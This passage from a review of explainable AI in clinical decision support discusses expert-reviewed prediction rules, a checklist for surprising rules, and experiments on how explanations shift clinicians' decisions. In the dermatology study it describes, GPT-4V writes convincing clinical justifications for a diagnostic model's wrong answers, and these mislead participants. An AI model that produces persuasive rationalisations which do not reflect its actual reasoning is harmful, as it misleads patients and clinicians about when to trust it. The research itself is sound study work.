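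### Breathing tubes in children

The clearest later test of the method concerns extubation, the removal of a breathing tube. Removing the tube too early means having to put it back, while waiting too long exposes a child to lung injury and pneumonia. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,436 intubations in two children's intensive care units. Every four hours, the model predicted whether the child would be off the tube 12 hours later and not need it put back within 48 hours.

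RuleFit kept 46 rules. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them, each taking about 20 minutes. The researchers divided each ΔRank by the standard deviation of the answers, so that a disagreement with the clinicians counted more when their answers were similar. They then refitted the model without the most disputed rules, and in another version kept all the rules but penalized the disputed ones.

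| Model | AUROC, same unit | AUROC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Disputed rules penalized | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 3 most disputed rules removed | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 11 most disputed rules removed | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Removing three rules made no statistically significant difference in the unit that supplied the training data. In the other unit, it raised the AUROC by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), which means the model would rank about seven more of every 1,000 pairs of cases in the right order. Digitale and colleagues consider the gain unlikely to matter clinically. It may also be slightly overestimated, because they had no separate dataset for choosing how many rules to remove, and three was the best of the options they tried on the other unit's patients.

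It can be hard to tell whether a rule or the clinicians' estimate is right. The most disputed rule covered children who had been intubated for only 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had no record of being unfit for a breathing test. Clinicians rated their chance of coming off the tube among the highest. In the training data, none of them had come off it 12 hours later. But the share was 20% in later patients from the same unit and 40% in the other unit, so the zero in the training data was a poor guide to new patients.

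The clinicians may still have misread the rule. In the rule, "12 hours" meant only that the child had been on the tube for 12 hours so far. Digitale and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took it to mean that the team was ready to remove the tube at that point, which would indicate a child with healthy lungs.

Most of the ratings fitted the data well, and the review found no major data errors. However, the model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove a tube, because it treats children whose tubes nobody tried to remove the same as children for whom removal failed. Since the ratings and the outcome both reflect clinicians' habits, their agreement is weaker evidence about which children could have breathed unaided.

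### An early-warning system with 180 rules

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave experts a larger role. Their system monitors heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen second by second, and warns when it predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure or blood oxygen in the next three hours. They trained it on patients in Guangzhou, China, and also tested it on 4,177 patients from the Boston database.

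The researchers extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used sparse regression to cut them to 389. Three experts then scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). The stated criterion was to remove rules with an average score of 1 and an accuracy in the lowest third. That could remove at most about 130 rules, but only 180 of the 389 remained. The team also excluded rules that had the same vital sign rising and falling at once, which may account for some of the other removals.

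This criterion is very different from ΔRank. A rule was removed only if it was both implausible and inaccurate, so a rule that predicted well because of a coding error would have passed the scoring. Fifteen experts might have caught it at the next stage, when they looked at the training cases that triggered each of the 180 rules and changed or added conditions by majority vote. Software then tuned the cut-offs again.

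Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct (p) and the share of events the system catches (s) as 2ps/(p + s). On the Guangzhou test patients, the score rose from 0.48 with the original 3,198 rules to 0.52 with the 389 and 0.56 with the final 180. On the Boston patients, the final system scored 0.53, while the random forest scored 0.48 at its best setting.

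The final system was therefore more accurate by this measure, but how much of the gain came from the experts is unknown. The last step combined their removals and changes with new cut-offs, and software could have tuned the cut-offs of the 389 rules without the experts. The test on the Boston patients compared the final system with the random forest, not with the 389 unreviewed rules.

The F1 score also doesn't measure how early a system warns of an event. The expert-reviewed system caught 1,045 of the 2,529 events in Boston, typically 20 minutes ahead. At its best F1 setting, the random forest caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes ahead, but with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues think the experts' caution may explain why their system misses so many events. A ward with too many alarms might accept more missed events and later warnings in return for fewer false alarms, but a ward that needs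 time to prepare treatment might not.

### Checks for a surprising rule

A large ΔRank is a reason to investigate, and the cheapest checks should come first.

1. Count the patients and deaths behind the rule, then measure its risk again in patients whom the software didn't use to find it. The zero in the children's study would not have survived this check.
2. Ask the clinicians what they took the rule to mean, and see whether they agreed with one another. A median or a phrase such as "intubated for 12 hours" can mislead a whole group in the same way.
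3. Trace each variable back to the original records. Find out what the database stores when a value is missing, presumed normal or impossible to assess, and be suspicious of any cut-off close to the variable's average. Chen and colleagues automated part of this by searching risk curves for unusually sharp bends at the average, and found them in 4 of 13 numeric variables.
4. Divide the patients by treatment and by other factors that the model leaves out. If the surprise disappears once intubated and unintubated patients are separate, the variable is probably a proxy. Confounding by treatment, as in the asthma rule, can also show up here.
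5. Compare the rule with published research and with data from a hospital that works differently. Only if the pattern holds there, as the link between BUN and mortality does, is it reasonable to conclude that the clinicians' expectations need correcting.
6. Choose the remedy to fit the cause. A coding error calls for corrected data and a retrained model, and a proxy may call for a new variable, such as intubation. A real finding should stay in the model however much it surprised people. Then test the revised model on later patients or at another hospital.

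## What clinically worded explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A model that has passed such checks helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions with it. Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: liking (how useful or pleasant clinicians find a display), trust (how far they say they would rely on it), acceptance (how far they change their decisions toward the model's advice), and correctness (whether their decisions are right for the patient). An explanation can raise liking, trust and acceptance without improving decisions, because it can make both good and bad advice more convincing.

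Whether clinicians like an explanation is the easiest thing to study. The scoping review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* found that health professionals preferred grouped variables, simple charts and risks in whole-number percentages. They also wanted explanations to agree with clinical knowledge, but that preference is weak evidence of whether a model is right.

### How far doctors moved toward the advice

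The most direct test of clinical wording is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about a patient in a written vignette, saw advice from a decision-support system, and then decided again. The advice came as a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Each doctor saw six vignettes with each display. The researchers counterbalanced the order between doctors so that practice or tiredness would not favor one display.

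They measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

If a doctor first orders 2 units of blood, the system advises 6, and the doctor changes the order to 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. The value ranges from 0 when the doctor ignores the advice to 1 when the doctor adopts it completely. It is undefined when the first decision already matches the advice.

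Averaged over all 63 doctors, the results were:

| Outcome | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The third display did best on every measure, but it contained everything in the second, the SHAP display, plus an interpretation. The rise from 0.61 to 0.73 could come from the clinical terms, the additional information, or just reading a second argument for the same advice. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed another group of vignettes with SHAP values and an equally long text in non-clinical words.

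The experiment also can't show whether the doctors decided better. Weight of advice measures how far doctors move toward the system's answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a higher weight means better decisions only when the advice is good enough. For the doctor who starts at 2 units and is advised to order 6, the average weights would give a final order of 4 units with the first display and about 4.9 with the third. If the patient needs 6, the third display reduces the error from 2 units to 1.1. If the patient needs only 3, it increases the error from 1 unit to 1.9, and the ideal weight of advice would have been 0.25.

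The doctors' opinions and behavior did not always change together. Across the whole group, doctors who reported more trust and satisfaction also tended to accept more advice. But among doctors from surgical departments, average trust rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the clinical interpretation, while the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could easily be due to chance. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These subgroups are small, so the difference between specialties may not be real, but it shows why a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of acceptance.

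*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect on acceptance. Healthcare workers gave more weight to a system's advice when it came with an explanation, but the study did not compare clinical and technical wording.

### A popular display and uncertain decisions

*Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions* (Barda, 2019) describes a laboratory test of the display that the Pittsburgh focus groups had shaped. Seven residents, seven fellows and one attending physician prepared for ward rounds on six children in intensive care. A senior physician had chosen three cases that needed urgent attention and three that did not. For each child, the participants selected the information they would discuss on the round, decided whether someone should see the child urgently, and rated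 their confidence.

For all six cases, participants could see a summary of the case, the diagnosis, the laboratory results and the vital signs. For two cases they had nothing else. For another two they also had the model's predicted risk of death and a list of its inputs. For the other two they had the predicted risk and the final explanation display, which grouped the SHAP values by laboratory test or vital sign.

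| | No model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about urgency | 69% | 73% | 87% |
| 95% confidence interval | 49% to 85% | 54% to 88% | 69% to 96% |
| Average time per case | 8.0 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Participants who thought the system would be useful in their job | Not asked | 33% | 93% |

The explanation improved clinicians' opinions of the system. One resident described the prediction-only version as "drowning in the computer's output". But the explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, confidence or speed. The odds of a correct decision were 2.93 times as high with the explanation as with no model (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 10.93).

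That interval includes a small harm and a very large benefit, so the test does not show that the explanation was useless. The test had only 89 responses, about 30 per display. Barda calculated that, with so few responses, a simple comparison with the no-model cases could reliably detect an effect only if the share of correct decisions reached at least 95%. The increase from 69% to 87% would matter a great deal on a ward if it were real.

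Other results suggest that the participants did not rely much on the model. Only four people mentioned it in their written reasons and spoken case presentations, six times in total. Several saw it as a way to check their own assessment afterwards. The model also predicted risk of death, while the participants had to judge how urgently a child needed a visit, and a child can be at high risk of death without needing a visit sooner than the others. Some participants thought the tool would be most useful for comparing patients, but in the test they assessed one child at a time.

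The explanation's effect on speed was hard to measure because participants got faster with practice. After adjustment for other factors, they took less than half as long on the sixth case as on the first. They also had to look up laboratory results in an unfamiliar format, which may have hidden any time the explanation saved.

Barda judged whether participants had selected the right information for the round by comparing their choices with those of a senior physician who had used the explanation display. This standard might have favored participants who used the same display, but they showed no visible advantage.

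### Format, content and the feeling of understanding

Clinical explanations usually come as sentences and SHAP values as a chart, so a preference for the clinical version could be a preference for text. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effect of content from that of format. They used QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts a family doctor would know, such as age, smoking and difficulty swallowing. These variables were already clinical terms, so the explanations differed only in how they were calculated and presented.

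The researchers compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. It resets one variable to a healthy baseline, leaves the others alone and reports the change in predicted risk:

effect of variable j = f(x) − f(x with variable j at its baseline)

One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. According to the text explanation, difficulty swallowing had raised the risk by 30.793 percentage points, age by 28.743 and indigestion by 22.111. The six listed effects add up to about 108 points, more than three times the patient's whole risk. The arithmetic is correct because the factors in this model multiply one another's effects, so removing any one of the four largest removes more than half of the risk. But a reader who takes the figures as shares of the risk will misunderstand them, even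 if each sentence seems clear.

The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 British medical students. Each saw a SHAP chart and an Occlusion-1 explanation, which was either a chart or a text. They rated how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it, both from 0 to 10.

| Difference in rating | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding: text compared with SHAP chart | +0.80 | +0.67 |
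| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 chart compared with SHAP chart | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.51 (not significant) |
| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 text compared with Occlusion-1 chart | +1.06 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Trust: text compared with SHAP chart | +0.46 | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Trust: Occlusion-1 chart compared with SHAP chart | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.57 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The results for the public support this, because putting the same numbers into sentences raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about a point. The evidence is weaker for medical students, who rated the text and the chart of the same numbers almost equally. Their trust was significantly higher only for the Occlusion-1 chart. The finding is a good reason to control format in a study of clinicians, but it doesn't establish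 that clinicians prefer text.

The study also tested whether people understood the explanations as well as they thought they did. Participants had to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The medical students were right about 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, although they had rated their understanding of the SHAP chart at 6.2 out of 10. The cardiologists who ranked a SHAP chart first in the German interviews also had trouble understanding it. One told Haas and colleagues, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

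Clinicians' feeling that they understand an explanation also seems a poor guide to how much it affects their decisions. Rago and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care doctors' prescribing decisions, in which explanations that listed influential variables had no benefit over the prediction alone. The doctors' own reports about the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their decisions.

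Earlier work on QCancer suggests the same. When family doctors saw its risk estimates for invented patients, their inclination to refer changed in 26% of cases, though they reversed their decision in only 3%. The changed decisions agreed better with clinical guidelines. In a follow-up study, adding a chart of the variables' weights increased neither trust nor use of the advice, so the risk estimate seems to have helped these doctors without an explanation.

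### When the advice is wrong

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues set out the theory that an explanation gives doctors context for a model's suggestion, which should help them reject an unsafe one. The danger is that a sensible-sounding explanation could instead make them more likely to accept it.

The largest recent test is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In it, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless moles. In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Each participant judged 12 images, with and without an AI system's answer. Some saw only the system's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat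 map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

The written explanations had the strongest effect on the public:

| Change in the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| AI's answer with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

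The AI was correct on 10 of every 12 images, so the written explanations improved accuracy overall. From these figures, they would lead to better accuracy than the AI's answer alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

The wrong explanations used proper clinical terms. Dermatologists check moles for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colors and a large diameter. When the diagnostic model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented features but often applied such criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. The language model generated a justification for the diagnosis it was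 given rather than a description of how the diagnostic model had reached it.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it, but this does not show that they were harder to mislead than the public. Their accuracy had little room to fall, because without help their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the public on its simpler task. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected.

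The study's measure of deference has a related weakness. It labels people deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would still misdiagnose two images with wrong advice 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. This makes it less surprising that the people labeled deferential had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

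A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that experience offers some protection against being misled. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in other studies AI misled medical experts too.

The written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the AI's answer alone. The answer alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's account of the study, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the explanation's effect relative to the answer alone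 runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4.

The explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Doctors who can tell when they might be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, a benefit that diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure.

The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Half the participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the answer, and half saw the answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians who received written explanations, the share labeled deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Given the problems with that label, this is only weak evidence that persuasive text is riskier before doctors have formed their own view.

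### How far results from images carry over

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from images, and its results are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that looks for the signs dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation lists those signs and marks them on the image. The 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with its diagnoses, and finally with the explanations as well. Because the order was fixed, practice could account for some of the change between phases. A later eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reported that such explanations also made dermatologists more accurate.

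This system may have done better than the GPT-4V explanations because its clinical terms are steps in its own calculation, whereas GPT-4V supplied reasons for another model's answer. If fidelity to the model's calculation explains the difference, clinical wording is safer in a model built from clinical terms than in text added afterwards. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and displays, so this remains a hypothesis.

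In work on other kinds of image, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations, and they say the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is still poorly understood. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats of language-model explanations for physicians in radiology, and they call the effect of format on medical decisions unclear.

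The studies of blood products, children's intensive care and QCancer used facts and measurements instead. These studies are closer to the models that predict death or septic shock from hospital records, but none measured whether clinical wording makes wrong advice more persuasive.

Some false explanations may be easier to catch when they are based on laboratory values. A doctor who knows which test and cut-off "low calcium" refers to can check the result in seconds. Whether a mole has an irregular border is partly a matter of judgement, and reading the words "irregular border" can change how a person sees the mole.

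Other errors are harder to catch than they are with images. The doctor can confirm from the chart that calcium is low, but can't tell from it that the model used only the number of calcium tests. Broader terms such as "septic shock" also involve judgement, much as "irregular border" does. A single patient's outcome can't show that a predicted risk of 10% was wrong, the way a biopsy can for a diagnosis of melanoma, because one in ten such patients would be expected to die even if the model were perfect.

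### A fair test of clinical terms

A fair test would change only the wording of the explanations. Two groups of clinicians would see the same patients, the same predicted risk from the same model, and explanations of equal length in the same format. One group might read "creatinine has risen 0.4 since its minimum" and the other "kidney function is getting worse". Because the clinical version leaves out the number, both groups would also need the same table of laboratory results beside the explanation. Otherwise the groups would differ in the information they had as well as the wording they read.

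Both explanations must also be equally faithful to the model, so a count of calcium tests could become "frequent calcium testing" but not "low calcium". Researchers could study the effect of such false headings in a separate comparison. A third group should see only the predicted risk, since either wording might be worse than no explanation.

The clinicians should decide before they see the advice and again afterwards, so that the researchers can measure acceptance. A panel that has seen neither the predictions nor the explanations should judge which decisions are correct. The patients should include some for whom the advice is misleading for a known reason, such as an awake patient with a breathing tube whom the database has given the lowest coma score. "Coma score 3" might prompt a doctor to check how staff had scored the patient, while "deep coma" might make the high risk seem obvious.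 But the clinical wording might instead expose the error faster to a doctor who can see that the patient is awake.

The researchers would then report correct decisions separately for good and misleading advice. If clinical wording led doctors to accept more of both, it would make the model more persuasive without helping them tell when to believe it. To help with that, the wording would have to lead doctors to follow more good advice without following more misleading advice, or to reject more misleading advice without rejecting more good advice.

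Such a test would need to be much larger than Barda's. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 73% to 87%, it would need about 125 independent decisions per group. Decisions by the same clinician aren't independent, so the number would be higher in practice. If one case in six involved misleading advice, as for the public in the skin study, each group would need about 750 decisions to include 125 of those cases.
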